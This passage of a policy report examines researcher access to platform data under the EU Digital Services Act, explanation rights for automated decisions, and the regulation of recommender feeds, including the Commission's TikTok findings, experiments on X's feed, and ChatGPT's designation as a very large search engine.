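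By default, the few researchers X accepted could collect a million posts a month for six months. According to Fabbri, that was a tenth of what Twitter's academic programme had allowed. The Commission objected to the volume but not to the six-month limit. It also found that X could not use its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from scraping (collecting public pages with their own software).

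On 17 February 2026, while X and the Commission were still arguing, the Higher Regional Court of Berlin ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit organisation, access to public data through the API, without a quota, until 30 June. The organisation wanted to study online debate before the Hungarian elections, and X had refused its request. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) describes the case from the claimants' side. The organisation had lost an earlier case about German elections because it waited too long to sue. German courts expect anyone who wants an urgent order to act within a month or two, so this time it set X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused.

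The main dispute was about where researchers can sue. X's European company is in Ireland, where litigation is expensive, and a lower court in Berlin had decided that it could not hear the case. The higher court treated the refusal of data as a tort, a civil wrong for which people can often sue where the harm occurs. It also held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves, without waiting for the Commission, and that an organisation can be a researcher. The ruling does not strictly bind other German courts, so they may disagree. It was also an urgent order for a single project, and a study not tied to an approaching election might not pass the urgency test.

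On 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for complying with its decision. X promised to stop forbidding eligible researchers from scraping public data, to assess applications faster and to provide free access in appropriate volumes. The board of national coordinators had found the proposed changes only partly adequate and the plan as a whole insufficient (The Brussels Times, *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*). The Commission then clarified several points that X must take into account. X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to make the changes and must then submit to an external audit.

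In *X's Data Access Remedies*, Samuel (2026) doubts that the changes will last. The Commission has not disclosed how the new assessment of applications will work. X may have offered the plan mainly to avoid daily penalties, and it has asked an EU court to overturn the decision. A volunteer tracker of applications had recorded no researcher who got direct access from X. Samuel proposes that researchers apply and compare what happens, which is probably the only test available before the audit. If X wins in court, it may be able to drop the plan. Researchers could still rely on Article 40(12), but the court might have narrowed what the article requires.

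Other companies have faced less pressure. In June 2025 AliExpress made binding commitments on researchers' access. In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. Preliminary findings carry no penalty because the company can still reply to the Commission's case. The Commission's May 2026 list of its actions on researcher access included the AliExpress commitments and the fine on X, but no outcome for Meta or TikTok.

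### Researchers and non-public data

Public data can show that a video about extreme dieting exists and how many people liked it, but not whether the service recommended it to teenage girls more often than to other users. To find that out, a researcher needs records of what individual users saw, which only the company has. Under Article 40(4) of the DSA, a regulator decides who gets access to such data.

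The detailed rules, known as the delegated act, are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) of 1.7.2025 supplementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) and took effect on 29 October 2025. Besides meeting the conditions for public data, applicants must belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge. The procedure then runs as follows:

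1. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the coordinator at home or to the one in the country where the platform is established. The home coordinator gives only an initial assessment.
2. The coordinator where the platform is established has 80 working days to decide, and can extend this if it gives reasons. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that sets the dates and conditions of access, and it publishes a summary.
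3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object that it does not have the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. The coordinator decides within another 15 days.
4. If the platform still objects, it has five working days to propose mediation, which it must pay for. The two sides have 20 working days to begin and up to 40 more to finish. The coordinator may decline, and the mediator cannot overrule it.

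These steps would take about 33 weeks if everyone used the full time allowed. The platform can also go to court at any stage. In Ireland, a company that thinks a researcher is entitled to nothing may have to appeal as soon as it receives the request, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

Most of the work falls on Ireland, whose coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated when it surveyed researchers in 2025. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next* reports that 103 of the 116 who answered planned to apply within a year, and that they expected to submit 602 applications. By 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the procedure opened, coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*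 (2026). Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference on 16 September 2026 that none had yet succeeded, according to Bruns's summary of her talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

One of the first rejections helps to explain the slow start. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a request for TikTok data to study how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team of two computer scientists and a lawyer applied through the Dutch coordinator on the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 for failing five of the seven conditions. All three researchers worked full-time at universities, but they failed to prove it because their documents were not in English or Irish. They also had not justified the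 data and period they wanted, or given enough detail on security, commercial independence and what they would publish.

Goanta and Iamnitchi partly blame themselves for applying before the regulators had issued guidance. They had treated the application like a bid for a research grant, but it was a legal procedure that required their universities' lawyers, data protection officers and security staff. They had also expected Dutch law to apply, but the decision fell entirely under Irish law. An applicant who wanted to contest such a refusal would have to do so in Ireland. The Berlin ruling removed that obstacle for public data. The amount of preparation also favours large universities and may leave smaller ones with only the public data.

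### What counts as data

Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", although Article 40 depends on the word. An introductory recital in the delegated act gives examples, including what individual users saw, the data behind recommendations, advertising prices, test results for new features and records of changes to moderation systems. Source code is not among them, but the list is not exhaustive. Companies must also supply documentation that researchers need to understand the data.

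Companies have argued for narrower readings. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) examined ten responses, covering 15 of the 25 designated services, to the Commission's consultation on the draft rules. Amazon and Booking.com wanted "data" to mean only raw quantitative datasets. X objected to giving any access to raw data. Meta argued that a company should not have to create data it does not already collect, for example by building new logging software.

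Meta's argument has some merit, because a right to see existing records is different from a right to commission new ones. But it would let a company avoid scrutiny by recording little. A platform that never logged which posts a user scrolled past could truthfully say it had no data on exposure, and under the delegated act, the absence of data is a ground for changing a request. The AI Act addresses this problem by requiring high-risk systems to keep logs, but the DSA's rules on researcher access contain no similar duty.

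A narrow definition would also exclude much of what researchers need to understand a recommender. If a company changed its ranking formula in March, researchers could see from click figures that behaviour shifted, but they might learn only from an internal memo why the company made the change and what it expected. Annabell warns that companies' definitions suit computer scientists and may shut out researchers who work with documents and other qualitative material.

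Researchers must describe data they have never seen. *Seeing in the dark* calls this a problem of "unknown unknowns" and cites it as a reason for broad access, including to data about how whole systems work. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but these need not be complete, and researchers may request data that isn't listed. Annabell found that Zalando, an online clothes shop, listed test results and moderation documents, while Meta and Google mostly linked to existing datasets and tools. Weller called the catalogues superficial.

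Companies also differ on which data counts as public, and each company's definition determines whether a researcher can apply to the company or must use the much slower procedure for non-public data.

### People affected by a decision

On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on how much the GDPR requires a company to explain to a person whom a system has turned down, and on whether the company can refuse by citing trade secrets, as SCHUFA had.

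A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's finances too weak. The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a concise form that the customer can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result.

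Such an explanation can be useful and still leave a lot out. Suppose an applicant scores 46 and the pass mark is 50. Each extra year at the same address adds two points, and paying off a debt adds five. The agency could truthfully say that two more years at the address would have been enough, and never mention the debt, which the applicant could have paid off that week. The Court's wording does not settle which of several true explanations a company must give. An applicant who asks about a particular fact, such as the debt, will probably learn more than one who asks only for the reasons.

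The Court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision did. This process can protect real secrets, but it can be slow. The customer had already won a ruling in Austria that the agency owed an explanation, but had to go back to court because the city authority responsible for enforcing that ruling thought the agency had done enough.

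These rights mainly concern automated decisions, so an office may escape them if a caseworker really reviews each file. Article 86 of the AI Act is meant for such cases and applies even when a human signed the decision. It covers high-risk systems in nearly all the areas listed in Annex III. A person can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a decision if the deployer based that decision on the system's output and it has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

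The article gives no right to see the log, the model or the provider's documents, and it applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right. People may also find it hard to use before December 2027, because it depends on a system counting as high-risk and the EU has postponed the high-risk rules for the listed purposes until then.

### The deployer

The benefits office has to give that explanation, but it may know little more than the claimant. Under the AI Act, a provider must give deployers instructions that describe a high-risk system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs. The full technical documentation is for the authorities, and the Act gives deployers no general right to the training data, weights or source code.

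The office may not have access even to the logs. Deployers must keep the logs that they control, which works if the software runs on the office's own computers. If it runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier may hold the logs and the office may see only a score. The office could record each score, but it could not tell whether a change in the scores came from different claimants or from a new version of the model. It also could not rerun an old claim to find out why it was refused.

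A deployer in this position depends on its contract. Before signing, the office can ask for exportable logs of the inputs, score, threshold and model version for each claim. It can also ask for a copy of the system to test with its own cases, notice before each update, and permission to show the results to an auditor. Without such terms it has to negotiate, and after several years of dependence it has little bargaining power. Article 86 may help a little, because an office that owes claimants an explanation has good reason to insist on one from its supplier.

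Banks that buy credit scores have the same problem. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling lets a customer who was refused credit go directly to the agency that calculated the score. A deployer that only buys scores cannot use the ruling itself, because the right belongs to the person the data describe.

### Privacy, secrets, security and gaming

Objections to wider access are often self-serving, but some are sound. In the 2010s an academic passed data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom did not know, to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Records of what people watched late at night are at least as sensitive. But Weller noted that platforms that call their data too sensitive for researchers regularly sell the same data.

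Sharing only aggregated data is the simplest way to protect privacy, but aggregates can hide how harm is distributed. If a platform reports that harmful videos make up 2% of what 1,000 teenagers watch, each teenager could be seeing a few such videos, or 20 of them could be seeing nothing else. Averages can also reveal information about individuals. If 12 pupils spend an average of 10 hours a week on a service, and the average falls to 9 hours when one pupil is left out, that pupil spends 21 hours a week there (120 hours minus 99).

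A secure room preserves the detail in the data but restricts what researchers can do with it. It is usually a protected computer system where they log in and analyse the data without taking a copy. The delegated act lets a coordinator require a secure room, whose operator must give each researcher a separate identity, limit them to the approved data, record their access and provide enough computing power for the project. This arrangement addresses most of the concern about leaks.

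When only the original team may see the data, other scientists cannot check a finding by rerunning the analysis, as they normally would. Goanta and Iamnitchi think that research on very sensitive data may need new forms of peer review. One remedy would be to let a second approved team into the secure room where the first team worked.

Secure rooms also protect trade secrets, because a researcher can study a ranking model without being able to give it to a competitor. The delegated act takes this approach. Under it, commercial interests are a reason to change how a company gives access, but they do not automatically justify refusing it. The AI Act protects secrets by staging access, with documents and data first and code only if they prove insufficient. Staged access takes longer, which matters less to a permanent regulator than to a researcher with a two-year grant.

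Security and gaming are better reasons to limit what people publish than what they may examine. A spammer who knew a filter's exact rules could write messages that avoid them, and a dishonest claimant who learned that an office never checks claims below £500 could claim £499. But a vetted researcher can measure how well the filter or the threshold works and publish the result without revealing the rule. Explanations to affected people are harder to confine, because anyone who receives one can pass it on. The harm this does depends on which factor the explanation reveals. Telling someone that an unpaid debt lowered their score mostly encourages them to pay the debt, but telling them that a certain phrase in their application raised the score encourages everyone to use that phrase.

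None of these safeguards ensures that the data are complete, since the company under study supplies them. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée* reports that Victor Alamercery, a Commission official, acknowledged this at a meeting in Paris in November 2026 and said that researchers would have to compare several sources. For example, French researchers collected the advertisements that a sample of X users saw in 2023 and 2024, and found only 58% of them in X's advertisement archive. Nobody could have found the gap by studying the archive alone, which is a strong argument for letting researchers scrape public pages or collect data from volunteers even where a company offers official access to its data.

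### Britain and the United States

Britain gives its regulator much stronger powers to examine online services than it gives independent researchers. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can demand information from services and watch their algorithms at work. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations requiring services to share information with independent researchers, but ministers have not done so, so researchers cannot apply for access under it. In September 2026, Boutopoulou (2026) was still arguing for better access in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. She points out that the government expects new protections for teenagers on Meta's services to extend to Britain, and asks who will be able to check independently whether they work.

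Meta agreed to those protections in the United States, as part of a multi-billion-dollar settlement that still needed a court's approval in August 2026. Lawsuits are an important way to get internal documents there, because each side can demand relevant records from the other, but they help only people with a claim and the money to pursue it. No general federal law gives researchers a right to platform data. Tech Policy Press' *In Critical Condition* describes the DSA's framework as the only one required by law. American researchers can use it if they study risks in the EU, because Article 40 doesn't require them to live there.

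In the United States, people who are refused credit have a stronger right to information than researchers do. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give them the specific main reasons for the refusal, or to tell them that they can ask for those reasons. The right does not extend to benefits or most other public services. It applies whether a computer or a loan officer made the decision, so borrowers do not first have to prove how much an automated score counted.

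## The regulation of recommender systems

A regulator that can see how a recommender system works still has to decide what, if anything, the company should change. In a social media feed, the most important choice is usually how much weight the ranking formula gives each predicted user response. European law mostly regulates the formula indirectly, by requiring platforms to explain their systems, offer users choices and assess risks. In November 2026 the European Commission was more specific and suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time to decide what people see.

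### How a feed is ranked

The largest platforms hold hundreds of millions of items, too many to score every time someone opens an app. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe the usual solution, in which the system retrieves a smaller set of candidates and then ranks them with a scoring model. Candidates might include new videos from accounts the user follows and videos that people with similar habits have watched. For each candidate, the system typically predicts several responses, such as whether the user will watch to the end, like the video or share it. It then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. X's published code combines predictions for 15 kinds of engagement this way.

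Suppose a feed ranks videos using only two predictions, how likely the user is to watch a video to the end and how likely she is to say, if asked, that she wants more like it. A dieting video gets 0.9 for watching and 0.2 for stated interest, while a cookery lesson gets 0.5 and 0.8. If the company weights watching at 0.8 and stated interest at 0.2, the dieting video scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 and the cookery lesson scores 0.56. If the company swaps the weights, the cookery lesson ranks first, with 0.74 to the dieting video's 0.34.

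| Weight on watching | Weight on stated interest | Dieting video | Cookery lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

The predictions are the same in every row. Engineers could make them more accurate, but that wouldn't determine which response the company ought to value, so whoever sets the weights is making policy. When two videos are nearly tied, a tiny adjustment to the weights is enough to reverse their order. Lowering the weight on watching from 0.61 to 0.59, and raising the other weight by the same amount, puts the cookery lesson first.

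YouTube made a choice of this kind around 2011 and 2012, when it stopped relying mainly on clicks and began to favour videos that kept people watching. Gamba and colleagues report two explanations. One is that clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, so viewing time was a better sign that people found a video worthwhile. The other is that longer viewing meant more advertisements. Both can be true, but they differ on whether the change mainly served viewers or YouTube.

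Changing the weights has no effect on a video that the system never retrieves as a candidate. A company can also predict viewing time and reward it, as in the table, or use a person's viewing history to predict something else. If the company set the weight on viewing time to zero but still used a person's history to predict her stated interest, lingering over dieting videos could still bring her more of them. A rule against using viewing time therefore has to specify which use it forbids.

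### Disclosure, choice, risk duties and limits on design

Laws on recommender systems contain four kinds of rule, which require companies to disclose how the ranking works, offer users a different feed, assess and reduce the risks, or leave out a particular feature.

Article 27 of the DSA requires online platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change the parameters. This helps users understand why a video appeared, but it need not reveal much about the platform's policy. A platform could truthfully write that watching counts for more than stated interest whether the weights were 0.8 and 0.2 or 0.55 and 0.45. In the example, switching between these pairs changes whether the dieting video or the cookery lesson comes first.

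Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. That version might show the newest posts first, or whatever is popular in the user's country. The rule protects people who object to personalisation and know where to find the setting, but it does not change the feed that everyone else sees.

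Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, which, in Peers's summary, include harm to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being. A company must assess these risks every year and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact. Its measures to reduce them must be reasonable, proportionate and effective, and Article 35 says they can include adapting recommender systems. These duties can apply to any setting in a feed, including the weights. But the company proposes the remedy, so a dispute over what is effective can last for years, and the DSA's audits have done little to settle such disputes.

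A direct limit on design is much easier to check. An inspector can see within minutes whether an app sends notifications to a child at two in the morning. But lawmakers have to name the harmful feature in advance, and a company may replace it with another that has the same effect.

### Chinese and American feed laws

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since 1 March 2022, combine all these approaches. Providers must review their systems regularly and publish their basic principles and main workings. They must let users turn recommendations off or choose ones that do not target their personal characteristics. They must also let users delete the tags used to target them, which Article 38 of the DSA does not require. The rules forbid models that induce addiction or excessive spending.

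The Chinese rules most closely resemble European law in the rights they give individual users. They also require providers to promote mainstream values, and services that can influence public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the state. Regulators can therefore use a power to inspect weights to protect users from a company or to make the company favour official views. The DSA gives the Commission no mandate to promote a set of opinions, although critics of its election and "civic discourse" provisions worry that vague duties could have a similar effect.

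New York and California both passed laws in 2024 against what they call addictive feeds. Broadly, the laws forbid platforms to give minors feeds that select or rank posts using data about them, unless a parent consents. A feed counts as addictive because it is personalised, so the state doesn't have to prove that the feed made anyone compulsive. The definition therefore also covers a harmless personalised feed of chess videos. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the attorney general finalises its rules, which she proposed in September 2025.

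American companies have challenged laws that restrict recommender systems under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it compiles posts according to its own content standards. It left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. In September 2025 the federal appeals court for California declined to block that state's feed restrictions as a whole, partly because whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works, but it blocked a requirement to hide the number of likes from minors by default. The court was ruling on a preliminary injunction, so it did not finally decide whether the law is constitutional.

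Platforms have reason to describe their recommender systems in conflicting ways. A platform has the best case for free-speech protection if it describes its ranking formula as an editorial judgement, but when answering complaints about harm, it may be tempted to say that the feed only reflects what people want to watch. The more weight the formula gives to predicted viewing time, the more accurate the second description is and the weaker the free-speech claim probably becomes.

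States can also get companies to change by suing them over harm to children. In September 2026 TikTok avoided a trial by agreeing to pay Alabama at least $100 million and to introduce time limits and other restrictions for teenagers, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). A settlement can take effect faster than a statute that is being challenged in court, but it covers only one company and leaves the legal questions unanswered.

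### The Commission's case against TikTok

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok under the DSA on 19 February 2024. On 6 February 2026 it published its preliminary finding that the app's addictive design breached the Act (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. In its view, TikTok had overlooked important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. It also said that users could easily dismiss the time-management tools and that parental controls took time and skill to set up.

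The Commission suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scrolling, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system. TikTok told Gizmodo that the Commission's findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" and that it would challenge them by every available means. In early March the Commission had still not published the full text of the findings, and its press release did not refer to specific articles of the DSA (Verfassungsblog, 2026), which made it hard for outsiders to judge the legal argument.

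The findings of 6 November 2026 concern TikTok's For You feed, the app's main stream of recommended videos. A senior official told AFP, in a report carried by Khaleej Times, that the February findings were about features such as notifications and the new ones were about the algorithm itself. The two overlap somewhat, since the February findings had already asked TikTok to adapt the recommender. The official also accepted that the Commission was now targeting a business model based on engagement, meaning how much people watch, like and share.

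According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission calls the result a "rabbit hole". A simplified, invented example shows how one can form without anyone intending it. Suppose one in ten videos in a girl's feed is about sadness on the first day. She watches those to the end and the rest halfway, and each day the system sets each topic's share of the feed to its share of the previous day's viewing time. Videos about sadness then make up 18% of her feed on the second day, 31% on the third and 78% on the sixth.

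She may be watching them because they upset her, and the system can't tell distress from enjoyment by viewing time alone. The system has also partly created its own evidence, because she can only watch what it shows her. Real feeds are more complicated, and TikTok says it varies what people see. The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok did not adequately assess the danger and that its measures do not reduce repetition enough.

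Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* explains that the Commission also thinks the "not interested" button may not be enough for users to change their feeds, because the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than users' express choices. Suppose, for example, that each completed video adds one point to a topic and each press of the button removes five. If a user finishes 30 dieting videos and presses the button four times, dieting still has ten points, so the feed continues to offer it.

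The Commission suggested that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok replied that the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented its platform's architecture and its commitment to safety, according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. It also said it gives users direct, intuitive control over what they see.

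Some outside evidence supports the Commission's account. Amnesty International's *France* (2025) describes three accounts that researchers registered as 13-year-olds in France and used by hand. The researchers watched the sad videos that appeared. Within 15 to 20 minutes, almost everything in the feeds concerned mental health, and up to half of it was depressive. Two accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes. In a separate test with automated accounts, the share of sad or depressive recommendations more than doubled when the viewing histories contained such videos.

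Three accounts are enough to show that a feed can narrow this quickly, but not how often it happens to real teenagers, who may watch less consistently than a researcher following a plan. The automated tests have a similar weakness because they follow a script. TikTok's records could show how many young users receive long runs of such videos and whether they pressed "not interested" first. The Commission can demand those records, and it used internal data in the investigation behind its February findings.

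### The feed without profiling

Article 38 already requires TikTok to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. According to the news site Infobae, an unnamed Commission official told Politico that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it. The figure is second-hand, and the reports give neither the period nor the method of counting.

Many people surely prefer personalised feeds, since a stream of generally popular videos can be dull. Others may keep them because they rarely change default settings or do not know that the option exists. The result on X in 2023 was very different. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24% of the American participants were using the chronological feed before the experiment began, although the algorithmic one was the default. X placed the two feeds in separate tabs, and the chronological one showed posts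 from accounts that users had chosen to follow. The comparison is rough because the participants were active users who had joined a survey panel, but it suggests that people are more willing to leave a recommender when the alternative is visible and worth using.

Even with a well-designed choice, a teenager whose feed keeps showing her videos about self-harm has to recognise the pattern and look for the setting when she may be least inclined to. This is a good argument for having risk duties as well as a choice of feed, and for starting children on a safer default.

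### What a preliminary finding can do

Like the earlier findings on researchers' access, these do not yet oblige TikTok to change anything. The Commission must first hear TikTok's reply and consult the board of national coordinators. It may then decide that TikTok broke the law and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also end the case by accepting binding commitments from the company, as it did in December 2025 over TikTok's advertising archive. The Commission has not set a date for a decision on the feed.

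Infobae, citing Politico's count, reports that in November the Commission accused TikTok of breaking EU rules for the fifth time and had not yet fined the company. The accusations of July 2026 concerned the protection of minors, and that month the Commission also made preliminary findings against the "addictive" design of Facebook and Instagram. Nobody will know how far Articles 34 and 35 allow a regulator to prescribe what a feed promotes until the Commission adopts a decision in one of these cases and the EU courts review it.

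### Viewing time against stated preferences

The case for giving viewing time less weight in recommendations is that people sometimes watch things they don't want more of. Someone with an eating disorder, for example, may find it hard to stop watching dieting videos. If she has said she doesn't want them, that is better evidence of her wishes than the time she spent watching.

Engineers have good reasons to use behaviour as a signal. Gamba and colleagues note that it produces far more data than ratings do and reflects what people do instead of what they say. Most users seldom rate or like anything, and some say they want documentaries but watch football. Likes and shares also give creators an incentive to ask for them. Researchers still disagree about whether viewing time measures satisfaction well or favours videos that people keep watching but later regret.

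Two of the Commission's suggestions may also be hard to combine. A platform that wants to rank by stated preferences has to predict them for videos a user has never rated, and her viewing history is probably one of the best predictors. Banning every use of it could make the feed worse at giving people what they say they want. A narrower rule would let the company use viewing history to predict stated interest but forbid it to reward viewing time for its own sake. This rule would be harder to enforce, because an inspector would have to see both the list of weights and how engineers had trained the models.

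A randomised trial could help choose between these versions. TikTok could assign some users to a feed that ignores viewing time, others to one that gives it a low weight, and keep a third group on the current feed. It could then compare how often each group sees long runs of videos on one harmful topic, how late they stay on the app, and what they say about the feed a month later. The company has the means to do this quickly. A regulator would need to agree the measures in advance, since the company could otherwise report only the ones that favoured its existing formula.

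### What happens when researchers change a ranking

Most of the published experiments concern politics, not mental health. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some Facebook and Instagram users. More than 20,000 users of each service took part over three months. Those with the chronological feed used the services less and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. The result, published in 2023, seemed to suggest that ranking has little influence on what people think.

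Gauthier and colleagues tested another explanation, that a feed's effects persist after someone turns it off. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the study and 3,759 had been using the algorithmic one.

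Turning the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. Among people who started with the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), which is small but clearly detectable. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect, even though that part of the experiment had three times as many participants. Neither change affected which party people supported or how polarised their feelings about the parties were.

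The difference between the two groups fits what participants did on X. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists. When they returned to a chronological feed, they kept following those accounts and seeing their posts. This explains the earlier Meta result fairly well, since nearly everyone in that study had already used a ranked feed for years. But people who had avoided X's default may differ from other users, and random assignment within each group does not remove that difference, which may explain some of the asymmetry.

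*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes a second experiment, which changed only one kind of post in the feed. The participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X during the summer of the 2024 election. They installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent it to a language model. The model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

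The extension left feeds unchanged for the first three days of the ten-day trial. For the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups saw their ordinary feeds. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in the part of the study that reduced hostile posts and 529 in the part that added them.

Participants rated their feelings about the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Reducing hostile posts made those feelings 2.1 degrees warmer than in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 4.1. Adding hostile posts made them 2.5 degrees colder, with an interval of 0.2 to 4.8. People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling when the extension removed hostile posts, and more when it added them. These changes in mood had disappeared by the post-experiment survey.

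Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect with about three years of change in Americans' feelings about the opposing party. The comparison helps convey the size of each effect but can make it sound longer-lasting than the evidence shows, because the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended. Both intervals also come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. The study is still persuasive because the two changes moved feelings in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts were the cause. Most participants also said they had noticed no difference in their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

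The researchers found no significant change in likes, reposts or time on the site. This weakens the argument that a platform would necessarily lose its audience if it made its feed less hostile, but it doesn't rule out a modest loss. Because participants' time on X varied greatly, a study of this size could easily miss a 2% fall, which would matter to a company that sells advertising.

### Where the experiments conflict

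The two studies of X found different effects on polarisation. Switching the entire feed to chronological order did not change it, but moving hostile posts did. The extension removed about 91% of the hostile posts that participants would have seen, while the chronological feed may have changed the amount of hostility rather little. Piccardi and colleagues also measured only how people felt about the other party, whereas Gauthier and colleagues combined feelings about both parties. One experiment took place in the middle of a presidential election and the other a year before it. Nobody has tested the two changes side by side, so it is impossible to say which of these differences matters most.

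The results raise a problem for Article 38. If a feed influences people partly through the accounts it leads them to follow, offering an alternative after years of use will not undo that influence. The feed a new account starts with would matter more. TikTok may be different. Its For You feed depends less on whom people follow than X's chronological feed does, so a change to its formula could take effect sooner. The brief changes in mood on X are consistent with this, but X is a different service.

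The hostile-post experiment suggests a more targeted remedy, demoting hostile posts, but someone has to define hostility. A company can define it under its own rules. If a regulator told the company to demote posts that oppose cooperation between parties, the regulator would be deciding which political opinions reach the public. Changing the weights on viewing time and stated preferences doesn't require judging particular opinions, and neither does ranking posts higher when people on opposite sides approve of them. Such changes can still help one side more than the other, so their effects need checking.

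Neither study shows whether the Commission's suggestions for TikTok would work. The participants were American adults on X, and the main outcomes were political. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on or off had no significant effect on well-being, but this is weak evidence about the effects on a 14-year-old watching weight-loss videos. The strongest public evidence on the narrowing of TikTok's feed comes from test accounts, so it cannot show effects on users' well-being.

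### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brought a chatbot under the DSA's strictest rules for the first time. OpenAI had declared an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. This figure covers ChatGPT's search function, so it leaves out people who only use the chatbot for other things. PPC Land points out that the Commission publishes the figures companies report without endorsing their method of counting.

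OpenAI has until January 2027, four months after the Commission notified it, to comply with the same Digital Services Act duties as other very large search engines, including keeping a public archive of its advertisements, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. The archive is somewhat urgent, the law firm Slaughter and May notes, because OpenAI had recently begun showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 European countries.

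The DSA defines a search engine partly as a service that lets people submit a query and receive results "in any format". Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued from this wording, before the designation, that a prose answer can be a search result. A Commission source explained the designation to Agence Europe more simply, saying that ChatGPT can send people to websites if they ask. The source added that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok in X.

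A reasonable objection to the designation is that the DSA treats search engines as intermediaries that help people find information others have published, while a ChatGPT answer is partly OpenAI's own text and may contain a claim that appears in none of the sources. Verfassungsblog responded that ChatGPT stores information from its users, but Google's search engine also does more than store things, and this doesn't explain who is responsible for a sentence the model invented. No court had interpreted the definition for a chatbot when Verfassungsblog published its argument. On balance the designation seems sensible, since many people now ask ChatGPT what they used to ask a search engine, but it makes clearer which duties apply than how to carry them out.

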